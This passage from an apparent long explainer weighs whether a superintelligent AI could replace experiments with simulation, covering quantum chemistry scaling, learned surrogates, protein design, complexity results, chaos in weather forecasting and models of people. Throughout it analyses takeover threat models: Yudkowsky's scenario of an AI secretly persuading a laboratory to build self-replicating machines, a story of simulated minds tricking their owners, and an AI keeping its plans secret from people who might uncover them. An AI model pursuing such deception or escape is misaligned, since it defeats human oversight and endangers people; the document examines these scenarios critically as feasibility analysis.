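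Computing time grows as N³ for the simplest version of DFT and as N⁴ for a more accurate method called GW, where N is the number of electrons. If a 128-core machine needs one minute for 100 electrons with simple DFT and 100 minutes with GW, then 1,000 electrons would take about 17 hours with DFT and about two years with GW. For 10,000 electrons, DFT would take two years and GW 19,000 years. Allowing more time would still not give 1% accuracy. Simple DFT is often wrong by a factor of two, and the most careful form of GW in the comparison was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

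People who expect a hard takeoff might answer that a superintelligence would find better approximations. The physicist asks how they could know. Mathematics limits how accurate an answer can be after a given amount of calculation, and greater intelligence can't change that limit. Band gaps are not even among the hardest material properties to calculate. The physicist then splits Yudkowsky's scenario into five steps, from persuading a laboratory to mix the first proteins to coordinating machines across the planet. The physicist guesses that there is over a 99% chance that at least one of these steps is beyond practical calculation.

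The physicist admits that the 99% is a guess, and it applies only to that plan carried out with hardly any experiments. The stronger argument is the more general one that a design with several stages needs accuracy at every stage, and that anyone who says a calculation is feasible should have a reason beyond the AI being very clever.

Several readers replied, and one asked whether physicists would still be using GW after another century of work on the problem. This is a fair point, because present methods are only the best that people have found so far, and nobody has proved that better ones are impossible.

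Another reply was that showing one calculation to be infeasible rules out only that calculation, and an AI could look for a different route. The physicist answered that anyone can say this about any obstacle, so it isn't evidence that one exists. A third reader pointed to AlphaFold 2. The physicist accepted that something similar might happen for band gaps, but saw no reason to assume two different problems are equally hard.

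The founder of a molecular nanotechnology company, who uses these programs, usefully distinguished simulating finished parts from simulating the reactions that would build them. Large, rigid parts that move slowly don't break chemical bonds, so engineers can simulate them with simple mechanical models whose computing time grows only as N². The reactions are harder to simulate. The founder said that they need N⁷ methods, which could handle nothing larger than helium. That is a great exaggeration, since Luise and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of energies of about CCSD(T) quality, many of them for molecules with several atoms. The founder argued more convincingly that chemists choose among approximations by comparing them with experiments, and that hardly any experiments exist for these reactions. An opponent replied that an AI might find new regularities in old data, or a narrow class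 of materials that is easier to calculate. The two eventually agreed that a good approximation might exist, but disagreed about whether anyone could find it without new laboratory work.

### How a learned surrogate avoids the cost

Machine learning has since provided a partial answer. The most common kind of learned surrogate in chemistry, a machine-learned potential, works like this:

1. Chemists take many small arrangements of atoms and calculate the energy of each with a slow method they trust.
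2. A neural network receives the types and positions of the atoms and estimates the energy. Training adjusts the network until its estimates match the calculated energies.
3. For a new system, the network adds up a contribution from each atom, which depends mainly on the atoms near it. Twice as many atoms therefore take roughly twice as much work.
4. The way the energy changes when an atom shifts gives the force on that atom. A program uses the forces to move all the atoms a tiny distance, and then repeats the calculation.

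The network doesn't represent the electrons, so it doesn't have to store combinations of their positions. It can leave them out because the energy is far simpler than the full quantum state. The energy usually changes smoothly as atoms move, and distant atoms often have little effect on it. Someone still has to run the slow calculations, but only once and only for small systems. But the network's estimates are unreliable when a new system is chemically unlike everything in its training data.

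Producing the training data can take a lot of computing time. *OMol25*, a collection that many recent potentials learn from, contains over 101 million DFT calculations, which took at least 6 billion hours of processor time according to *Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025). That is about 250 days on a million processor cores. The collection includes metal complexes, biomolecules and battery electrolytes, according to *UMA* (2025), which introduces a family of general-purpose potentials.

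Training on the finished data takes much less computing, and the amount needed is falling. In *DPA4* (2026), the average energy error on unfamiliar compositions fell from 8.02 to 0.92 kcal/mol as the network grew from about half a million to 25 million adjustable numbers. The largest version took 8,829 GPU-hours to train, compared with 129,024 for one of the UMA models.

The error of 0.92 measures the potential's distance from DFT rather than from reality, so it doesn't show chemical accuracy. The DFT approximation behind *OMol25* has an average error of 3.23 kcal/mol on the 55 chemical tests, and a potential that copied it perfectly would have the same errors.

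Luise and colleagues, who mostly work at Microsoft, tried to reduce those mistakes directly. Their model, Skala, learns the unknown exchange-correlation term, and an otherwise ordinary DFT program calculates everything else. The training set had about 400,000 energy differences, mostly from methods as accurate as CCSD(T). Skala came first in 32 of the 55 tests, and its average error across all of them is 2.8 kcal/mol. That is lower than the error of the best N⁴ approximation in the comparison, although the computation Skala needs still grows as N³.

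More varied training data improved Skala in a way that is hard to explain as memorization. Electrons that avoid each other have to move faster, so a certain part of the energy must be positive. Skala's predictions mostly broke this rule when the team trained it on only one kind of data, but satisfied it when they used the full set, although nothing explicitly required this. Skala's accuracy still varies between problems. Its average error is 12.7 kcal/mol on a set of problems that are notoriously hard for DFT, and 8.2 on different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms, where a much older approximation has an average error of 2.4.

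Skala is roughly what the physicist's critics had predicted, an approximation that gains accuracy without making computing time grow faster with system size. It also shows how an AI might go further without a laboratory. Calculations that scale as N⁷ can be run on small molecules to train a method that scales as N³, and that method can be run on larger molecules to train a potential that scales as N. A smarter AI could choose more informative examples and need fewer of them. But Skala's error is still 2.8 kcal/mol, above the target of 1, and errors from each stage carry over to the next.

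### From predicting proteins to designing them

Proteins were the first famous success for learned surrogates. A simulation that follows a protein's atoms can advance only about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) per step. Many proteins take around a millisecond to fold, so simulating the process takes about a trillion steps. Each step starts from the result of the last, so extra chips can't run the steps in parallel. Even at a millisecond of computing time per step, the simulation would take more than 30 years.

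AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of proteins without simulating how they fold. Its training database held about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over half a century. The system also compared each protein with related proteins in other species, because two parts of the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. The method needed both the measured structures and the sequences of related proteins, which people had spent decades collecting for other reasons.

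Designing a new protein is closer to what Yudkowsky's scenario requires. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of small proteins that GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, had helped to design by proposing their shapes. The designs were meant to attach to five human proteins. A partner company made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, notes that 18 of the 35 were for a single target and only one was for the hardest.

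One specialist model chose the amino acids for each shape, and two others selected the designs worth testing. The result therefore drew on the measured structures that such specialists learn from, as well as on GPT-6.2's general training. The general model was poor at predicting a whole structure from its sequence. OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while a specialist averaged 0.93. The general model did much better when it had a known structure and only had to write a new sequence for it. For one target, 85% of the designs worked, and for another, 62% did.

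For comparison, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the 19% success rate that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design model, reported. The targets were different, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Specialist models have also improved since then. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced RFD4-Proteina, which succeeds five to ten times as often as its predecessors on computational tests. One researcher used it to design a better pesticide-degrading enzyme in a few days, after an earlier attempt had taken months.

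A success rate of 10.9% is very useful to someone who has a laboratory. If every design had that chance independently, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90% of the time. But the same rate is nearly useless for building a complicated machine in a single attempt, because ten new parts that each work 10.9% of the time would all work together about once in 4 billion attempts. If each part worked 70% of the time, the chance that all ten would work is about 3%, and at 99% it is about 90%. Attaching to a target is also much easier than working as part of a machine.

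### What complexity theory can rule out

Some critics have tried to show in general that the computation required would prevent a hard takeoff. The technologist Ramez Naam argued that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get larger, and used computational chemistry as an example. He said that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a mind 70% as intelligent as itself.

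The writer Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that computational complexity doesn't rule out powerful AI. An AI could copy itself, so it can always produce a mind at least as intelligent as itself. More importantly, results about complexity usually concern exact answers in the worst case. The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard hard problem, but people have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly and found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so two programs whose running times grow at the same rate can differ in speed a thousandfold. Finally, small advantages can be decisive. For example, a chess program can beat the world champion in nearly every game without playing perfectly.

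Gwern's argument works well against the claim that complexity would keep AI weak, but it is much less useful to someone who needs a particular simulation to be accurate. A route that is 0.05% too long is excellent, but the total energy of a water molecule's electrons and nuclei is about 48,000 kcal/mol, and 0.05% of that is 24, far outside chemical accuracy. Errors partly cancel when chemists subtract one energy from another, though not reliably. The chess example has a similar limit, because a player only has to be better than the opponent, while a molecular machine has to work. Gwern concludes that establishing limits on what an AI can do requires a much more detailed analysis than complexity classes provide. Promises about what it can do require such an analysis too.

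Gwern's list of ways around complexity includes the possibility that a widely believed conjecture is false. In October 2026, one such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) time for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that an OpenAI system found a faster method. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which a Claude model discovered.

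The improvement is tiny for any problem that would fit in a computer. For n variables, the exponent in OpenAI's method grows as n·log log n/√(log n), only slightly more slowly than n. If the constant factor omitted from this formula were 1 and the logarithms were natural, the new method would become faster than the best older ones only at around 10^78 variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow predicts that the new method will never beat the one that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

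The faster 3-SAT method does not make molecules easier to simulate either. Writing down an exact quantum state takes 2^N numbers whether or not the hypothesis is true. Physicists can turn a 3-SAT problem into a search for a lowest-energy state, but nobody knows how to turn a general quantum problem into a 3-SAT problem of similar size, so the faster method does not carry over. The result does give a reason to trust hardness conjectures less, since experts had relied on this one since 1999 and many proofs that other problems are hard assumed it.

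Other AI results also show how insight can reduce computation. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a method for multiplying two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, where the schoolbook method takes n³. DFT programs spend much of their time on operations of this kind. If the new exponent applied to all of them, a thousandfold gain in computing would allow a system about 22 times larger instead of 10 times larger. Earlier methods of this type had so much overhead that nobody used them, and the same may be true of this one. Fortnow adds that the AI solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, so one can't count on it to solve the particular problem a plan depends on.

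A quantum computer could avoid the exponential storage, because N two-state components can hold the joint state of N two-state particles. The physicist who raised the band-gap objection thought this was promising for some problems. Better software alone would not be enough, though, because this approach needs quantum hardware.

### Simulating a whole world

A whole world might seem hopeless if 28 electrons are already too many. But a simulated world doesn't have to be exact in the way a molecular design does. In his 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom estimated that simulating all of human history would take about 10^33 to 10^36 operations. He assumed 100 billion people who live 50 years each, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. (The product is really nearer 10^34 to 10^37, but the inputs are too rough for a factor of ten to matter.)

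The estimate covers only brains. Bostrom thought simulating the environment down to the quantum level would be infeasible, but also unnecessary because the simulation only has to keep the people in it from noticing anything odd. It could leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars as a few numbers, and fill in microscopic detail only when someone looked through a microscope. If someone noticed a mistake anyway, the simulator could edit that person's memory or go back and rerun the scene.

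Even 10^33 operations is as much computation as ten million training runs of 10^26 operations each. A million chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take over 30,000 years to do it, or over 30 years with a thousandfold gain. Bostrom was imagining a civilization with planet-sized computers, which could do it in a fraction of a second. An AI that had just gone through a takeoff on existing chips would not have such computers.

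A smarter AI could instead simulate a smaller world. A world built around one observer needs only that person's brain and the surroundings they examine. Bostrom estimates that a brain takes 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^24 a year, which is less than a large training run. It is uncertain whether that is enough to simulate a brain. The simulation would also produce only a possible history, because reproducing the actual one would require data about the past that nobody has.

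A simulation can leave out detail only while nobody inside it checks for that detail. A simulated chemist who measures the band gap of zinc oxide has to get a believable answer, and so does another chemist who uses a different method. The simulator can look up answers that real laboratories have published. For a material that nobody has measured, it needs a calculation, a learned surrogate or a guess, and a guess is safe only if the simulated chemist has no better way to find the answer.

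## What more computing cannot supply: data, predictability and experiments

An engineer who wants to build something from zinc oxide needs its real properties, though a guess may satisfy a chemist inside a simulation. If those properties are too hard to calculate, someone has to measure them. Even an AI with unlimited computing would need such measurements. It would also face systems that nobody can measure precisely enough to forecast, and experiments that no amount of thinking can speed up.

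### Data that nobody has collected

Chess programs became far better than any person partly by playing against themselves. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that an AI could master chemistry or politics in a similar way, by practicing in a simulation. He argues that people have drawn the wrong lesson from chess, because gathering real-world data is "an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation". A chess program has all the rules, so its practice games are exactly like real ones, but nobody has complete rules for a living cell or a parliament. An AI that practiced on an inaccurate simulation of either would mostly get better at handling that simulation.

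Sotala makes the same distinction between games and social life in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, but thinks an AI could learn a lot from old data. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They predict a grandmaster's next move, then look it up to check. An AI could test its model of people in the same way against the huge record of conversations on forums, mailing lists and YouTube, without talking to anybody. This seems right for ordinary conversation, but it does not help with a chemical reaction that nobody has run, because there is no recorded result to check a prediction against.

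Lee's readers at Understanding AI mostly argued about degree. One wrote that real-world data had made AlphaFold and language models possible, but that such data don't exist for most future AI systems. Another suggested that one AI could simulate the world for a second AI, as a game master does in a role-playing game, but worried that it might mistake the conventions of fiction for facts. A third, who expects more from superintelligence than Lee does, agreed that it would need outside data, but thought they really disagreed about how much better its simulations would be than today's.

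### How much a little evidence can show

The best-known argument that very little data might be enough is Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second. The pattern encodes a picture of about 4.2 million bits, which takes a month and a half to arrive. By the time the next picture comes, ten years later, people have guessed that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, and the second picture supports this. They use the third to correct their laws of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. They eventually realize that they live in a simulation, and they outwit its much slower owners.

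Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely theory.

He accepts that there is a theoretical limit. One bit of evidence, the answer to a yes-or-no question, cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. So n bits can single out one possibility from at most 2^n equally likely ones. This limit is very generous. One reader recalls Yudkowsky's estimate that the basic laws of physics would take only about 500 bits to write down, and a webcam picture contains millions of bits.

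The data must also be relevant to the question. This is the main point of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a reply by the computational physicist who raised the band-gap objection. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract one another, so two falling apples should drift together. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a meter apart, the force between them is under three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds it would move each apple about a nanometer, a millionth of a millimeter. (The physicist's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. A film of falling apples therefore looks the same whether masses attract each other or everything just accelerates downward.

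The physicist concludes that scientists learn laws by isolating one variable at a time, and that intelligence cannot replace the equipment this takes. To measure the attraction between masses in the laboratory, for example, Henry Cavendish needed very heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's own statement of the limit, that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with.

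Some readers defended the apple claim. One argued that general relativity might seem about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind that already knew the mathematics of curved space, so that mind should consider it early. The physicist accepted this for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for someone who had seen only three frames. Another reader pointed out that a theory of the film must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which are much more complicated to specify than the laws of physics.

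The physicist's argument about the apple is stronger, but real AI systems start with most of the scientific record. Astronomy, which another reader brought up, is a better guide to what they could infer. Astronomers can work out what a distant star is made of from its light and detect a planet from a slight, regular dimming, but they cannot tell where the planet's islands are. Even these inferences use facts about atoms and light that people learned from experiments on Earth. The people in Yudkowsky's story also rely on other people's experiments. Before they build anything outside their simulation, they read their owners' physics papers and then trick somebody into mixing vials from a laboratory.

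### Chaos and the forecast horizon

More data is sometimes much less useful than one would expect. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows roughly exponentially. After a time t it is e^(λt) times as large, where λ is here the rate of error growth, not the exponent in the model of self-improvement. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size its user can tolerate. Solving for that moment gives the forecast horizon:

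t = (1/λ)·ln(tolerated error / initial error)

How far ahead a forecast can reach depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so reducing that error by a given factor always adds the same number of days. If errors double every two days (λ ≈ 0.35 per day), measurements a thousand times more accurate add about 20 days, because an error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold (2^10 = 1,024). Another 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement.

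| Errors double every | Days gained from 10 times better measurements | 1,000 times better | 1,000,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 days | 7 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 days | 17 | 50 | 100 |

Computing doesn't appear in the formula. More computing helps a forecaster whose model is crude or slow, but once the model is good, only better measurements make it possible to forecast further ahead. For the weather, that means more satellites, balloons and sensors.

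Weather forecasts may be even harder to extend than the table suggests, because small errors can grow faster than large ones. An error in the position of a single cloud may double within an hour or so, while an error in the position of a large storm system takes days to double. Each improvement in measurement would then extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added five days, the second two and a half, and each later one half as much as the last, infinitely many improvements would add only ten days in total. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors at small scales limit forecasts in roughly this way, and many meteorologists came to regard two weeks as an absolute limit.

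*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week figure to a 1966 report, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. More recent critics say that Lorenz's 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes, as he later acknowledged, and is a poor guide to the true limit. More complete models have given a somewhat later limit. In one set of experiments, the errors took about 17 days outside the tropics, and more than 20 days within them, to level off, at which point the forecast was useless.

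### AI weather models

Weather forecasting is one of the clearest successes for learned surrogates. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a model with only 36.7 million adjustable numbers, trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather between 1979 and 2015. Its forecasts were competitive with those of a leading traditional system, and such models run much faster than programs that solve the equations of the atmosphere. Because its training penalized large misses heavily, GraphCast tended to predict a blurred average of the possibilities when the future was uncertain. Such a forecast avoids large misses but may be useless to somebody who needs to know where a storm will be.

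Because GraphCast is a neural network, researchers can also run it in reverse, asking how a small change in the starting state would have changed the forecast. Vonich and Hakim used this to look for better starting states:

1. They started a forecast from the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere on some date in 2020.
2. They compared the forecast with what the weather actually did.
3. They calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and made them.
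4. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast.

Across 732 starting times, the adjusted states reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set with longer adjustments, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed accurate enough for practical use until day 27.5 and had some detectable skill up to day 33.

This method requires data on the weather it is predicting. The result shows that starting states exist from which GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month, but Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find them in time to make a forecast. The version of GraphCast they used also divides the world into squares about 110 km across, which is too coarse to represent the small-scale processes that worried Lorenz. When they gave the same adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model,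 its error fell by at most 21%.

The small gain in the second model suggests that many of the adjustments to the starting state had compensated for GraphCast's faults. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested this by adjusting the model instead of the starting state. The forecasts improved about as much. When they adjusted both at once, the improvement was similar however they divided the correction between the two. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. This reduced the gap between the two models' gains from 64% to 10%, and the adjustments to GraphCast now made the corrections that suited only GraphCast.

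An AI reanalyzing old data would face the same ambiguity. A simulation that reproduces the past may have the wrong laws and a wrong starting state, with errors that happen to cancel out. Comparing several independent models helps, and a smarter AI could presumably do this better than people.

The AI could also get more out of today's observations, but the length of a useful forecast would still grow only with the logarithm of the reduction in starting errors. In the adjusted forecasts, errors doubled every 5.8 days for most of the first two weeks. Even at that fairly slow rate, which may not match the real atmosphere's, extending the forecast by a month would require starting errors about 36 times smaller.

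Chaos is a serious objection to simulating a particular future in detail, but a much weaker one to designing a machine that works. It makes some predictions hopeless without affecting others. We can predict roughly when a kettle will boil, even though we can't predict where a particular water molecule in it will be in a minute. An engineer can also choose designs that work despite the unpredictable details. If the energy needed to break a certain bond varies by 5% for reasons too complicated to calculate, a machine that supplies 10% more than the average will still break it.

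### How far expertise can reach

Predicting people is somewhere in between, because some of their behavior is regular and some depends on accidents. Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from little data, which actions will further one's goals. On this view expertise is a kind of prediction, and people can acquire it only in fields where there are stable connections between what they can observe and what happens next, and where they get quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges become very good at their work, but stock brokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists generally do not, even with long experience.

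An AI would face these conditions too. Sotala asks, for example, how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. History would surely have been very different, but there seems to be no way of knowing how.

Sotala argues that people may be nowhere near such limits, partly by pointing to weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a good theory. A forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock provides further evidence. Participants gave probabilities for political events such as a missile launch or a country leaving the European Union. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing, the best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, scored 0.25 in the first year, while the others scored 0.37. In the second year the superforecasters improved to 0.07. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were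 more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead.

If chaos had been the main obstacle to those forecasts, tripling the horizon would have taken enormously better information. But the superforecasters had much the same news as everybody else, and at least some of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. Sotala infers that modest improvements in reasoning can bring large gains, and that an AI that could track more causes at once might do considerably better. This argument is convincing for events up to about a year away. Further ahead, even good forecasters do badly, and their accuracy on political events falls toward chance after three to five years. Superforecasters have also not shown any ability to foresee shocks like the attacks of September 11, 2001, although Tetlock argues that the consequences of a shock may be much easier to predict once it has happened.

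Sotala adds that people can use an explicit simulation's mistakes to improve it. An economist predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The forecast was mostly right, but the government closed unproductive factories more cautiously than it had promised. The economist could add the government's caution to the next version, but somebody had to wait and see what Poland did to discover that it mattered.

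### Why experiments take time

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) is mainly about waiting. Every physical process has its own characteristic time. Bacteria need time to divide and concrete needs time to set, and a test of either takes at least that long. A drug meant to prevent heart attacks over ten years takes ten years to test directly. Doctors can sometimes use an early sign such as blood pressure instead, but only because earlier researchers followed patients long enough to learn what it predicts.

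A simulation can run faster than the real process if it can leave out fine detail, as a weather model does. Takahashi argues that this usually fails when the goal is to discover the properties of the basic parts themselves. The program then has to calculate at a finer level than the process of interest, and generally runs slower than real time. Simulating protein folding atom by atom is an extreme case. Learned surrogates weaken Takahashi's point because they can skip the fine level entirely, but they need examples to learn from.

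On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares list running many tests at once as one way around the delay. Suppose a chemist wants to find the highest of 1,000 temperature settings that a material can survive, and each test takes a week. Testing one setting at a time and halving the range after each result takes ten weeks and ten tests. Running 31 tests at once takes two weeks and 62 tests, and running 999 at once takes one week. Running more tests at once saves time but needs more laboratory space, and it can't produce the answer in less than a week. A project in which each experiment depends on the last one's result still needs at least one week per step.

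They also suggest replacing the slow equipment. Instead of ordering many drugs separately, an AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make all of them, or one that responds to radio signals so the AI can control it directly. If it was unsure which of ten theories was right, it could build a device that would work under any of them. These are good ideas if the devices work, but somebody would have to develop them first, and a radio-controlled bacterium would probably need a lot of testing.

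Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which was supposed to take 15 years and finished two years early. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and machines. If "most" means just over half, they were working more than five times as fast as before. This is strong evidence that clever people can remove a bottleneck, but it also shows how long that can take, because the better machines came from years of laboratory work.

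Yudkowsky and Soares think Einstein's work shows that a good enough thinker can sometimes do without a new test. They say eight years passed before astronomers could test general relativity by measuring how far the Sun bends starlight during the 1919 eclipse. They argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

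The eight years seem to run from 1911, when Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. He corrected the figure when he finished the theory in 1915, without any eclipse measurement. This makes the example better for their purpose, since he removed the error by thinking. But he could check his answer against Mercury's orbit only because astronomers had tracked the planet with telescopes for generations. The same method would not work on a question for which nobody had made the relevant observations.

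In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin makes a stronger claim in the other direction. Constantin now expects AI companies to create minds as intelligent as people in every sense, but still thinks that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. On this view, a language model trained only on digital data will not invent molecular nanotechnology, and no future version of AlphaFold will replace laboratory experiments in biotechnology. This last claim is about replacing experiments entirely, so an AI that needed a tenth as many would transform biotechnology without proving Constantin wrong.

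Nobody knows how many experiments a particular technology would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but little about how difficult specific inventions are. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying the AI workers' abilities and equipment, and estimating how long they would need. Epoch AI could name only one public example, an analysis by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system and found that an economy with plenty of robot labor could double its capacity within weeks.

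Epoch AI also gives two cases in which calculation came long before construction. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before the first one was in place. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes. Both men relied on well-tested physics, and they established that a machine was possible. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the speed a rocket can reach, but it doesn't show how to stop a particular engine from exploding. An AI would certainly have needed less than 41 years, but it would still have had to test engines.

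### When simulation carries over to reality

Yudkowsky and Soares mention robots as a case where thinking replaced experiments, because AI systems have sometimes learned to control robots purely in simulation. This works quite well for walking. In 2019 engineers at ETH Zurich trained a four-legged robot's controller in a simulator, and it then ran successfully on the real machine. Standard equations described the robot's motors poorly, so the engineers first recorded data from the real motors, trained a small network to imitate them, and built that network into the simulator. Lee was right that the simulation needed real measurements, but a few minutes of data were enough.

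In the same year, OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The team didn't know the exact friction and sizes of the real parts, so they varied them at random in the simulation to teach the controller to handle a range of conditions. The real hand solved some cubes, but it succeeded in only about a fifth of attempts at the hardest scrambles. Robots have improved a great deal since then, but the result still shows that a huge amount of practice may not make up for a simulator that misses something about the contact between the fingers and the cube.

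Living cells are much harder to simulate, because many of their parts are poorly measured. In 2012 a team at Stanford University simulated the whole life cycle of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. The simulation combined 28 smaller models and used over 1,900 measured values from the scientific literature. Simulating one cell division took about ten hours, roughly as long as the real cell needs. The simulation correctly predicted whether the bacterium could survive without a given gene about 79% of the time, but this bacterium needs most of its genes, so always predicting death would also be right most of the time.

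Where the simulated growth rate differed from the real one, the researchers could work out which enzymes probably had the wrong values, and then measure those enzymes. A smarter AI would probably use simulation in biology the same way, still doing experiments but choosing them much better.

### Steering instead of predicting

Many goals don't require an accurate long-range prediction, because whoever pursues them can correct errors on the way. A navigator sailing from Lisbon to New York can check the ship's position now and then and correct the course, without forecasting every gust.

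Steering a chaotic system can require far less precision than forecasting it. If errors double every two days, a forecast 40 days ahead magnifies the initial error about a million times. Somebody who could measure the system every two days and push it back on course would only have to deal with one doubling at a time, and would only need a simulation good enough to choose the next push. Measurements twice as precise as the goal requires might then be enough, whether the system had to be kept on course for 40 days or 40 years.

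This considerably weakens the argument from chaos. An AI could run a factory, a research program or a political campaign even if it couldn't predict how any of them would look in a year. It could also make up for a poor simulation of molecules by building something, seeing what went wrong and trying again, as engineers do.

To steer a system, though, the AI has to observe it often enough and act on it strongly enough to change its course, which nobody can yet do to a hurricane. Other people may also counteract what the AI does. Takahashi argues that an AI competing with intelligent rivals has to predict their actions further ahead than the time they take to respond. Because the difficulty of many such problems grows exponentially with their size, extra computing generally gives only a logarithmic advantage. An AI with ten times its rivals' computing might therefore predict only slightly further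 ahead, though a slight lead can still be enough to win some contests.

An AI that steers, correcting its mistakes as it goes, can manage with much less accurate simulations. But it has to make some of those mistakes in the real world, where people may notice them. That makes secrecy harder, and Yudkowsky's scenario of self-replicating machines depends on secrecy.

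## How well people can be simulated

To keep a secret, an AI needs to predict the behavior of anyone who might uncover it. The AI might also simulate people to find out what goals it should have, which would take much greater accuracy. It could attempt either task in two very different ways.

A behavioral model uses records such as interviews, survey answers and past choices to predict what someone would say or do, and it doesn't have to work the way a brain does. A brain emulation starts from a scan of a particular brain and computes how its parts affect one another from moment to moment. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) suggests that this could work even if nobody understood how the brain produces thought, as long as scientists knew how each small part responds to its neighbors.

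*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating one with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if someone asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model would probably make something up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

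### Predicting answers from interviews

The best-known behavioral models of particular people come from a study of 1,052 American adults. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview each participant for two hours, then gave the transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. Stanford HAI's *AI agents simulate 1052 individuals personalities with impressive accuracy* reports that on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the models matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own two weeks later.

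A much cruder model also gets a high score when its accuracy is divided by people's consistency, so this score doesn't mean the simulations are close to perfect. A November 2026 revision of the study gives the raw figures for the survey.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
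| A model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks earlier or later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic facts alone are 76% as accurate as people are when repeating their own answers. Interviews and surveys together close about 65% of the remaining gap, and the extra training raises that to 77%. The personal data also improved predictions of personality, but not of choices in economic games played for money.

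A very good model could predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them, and still be wrong quite often. Suppose someone gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question four times out of five, at random. Two of their answers will agree 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts their usual answer will be right 80% of the time.

### Digital twins

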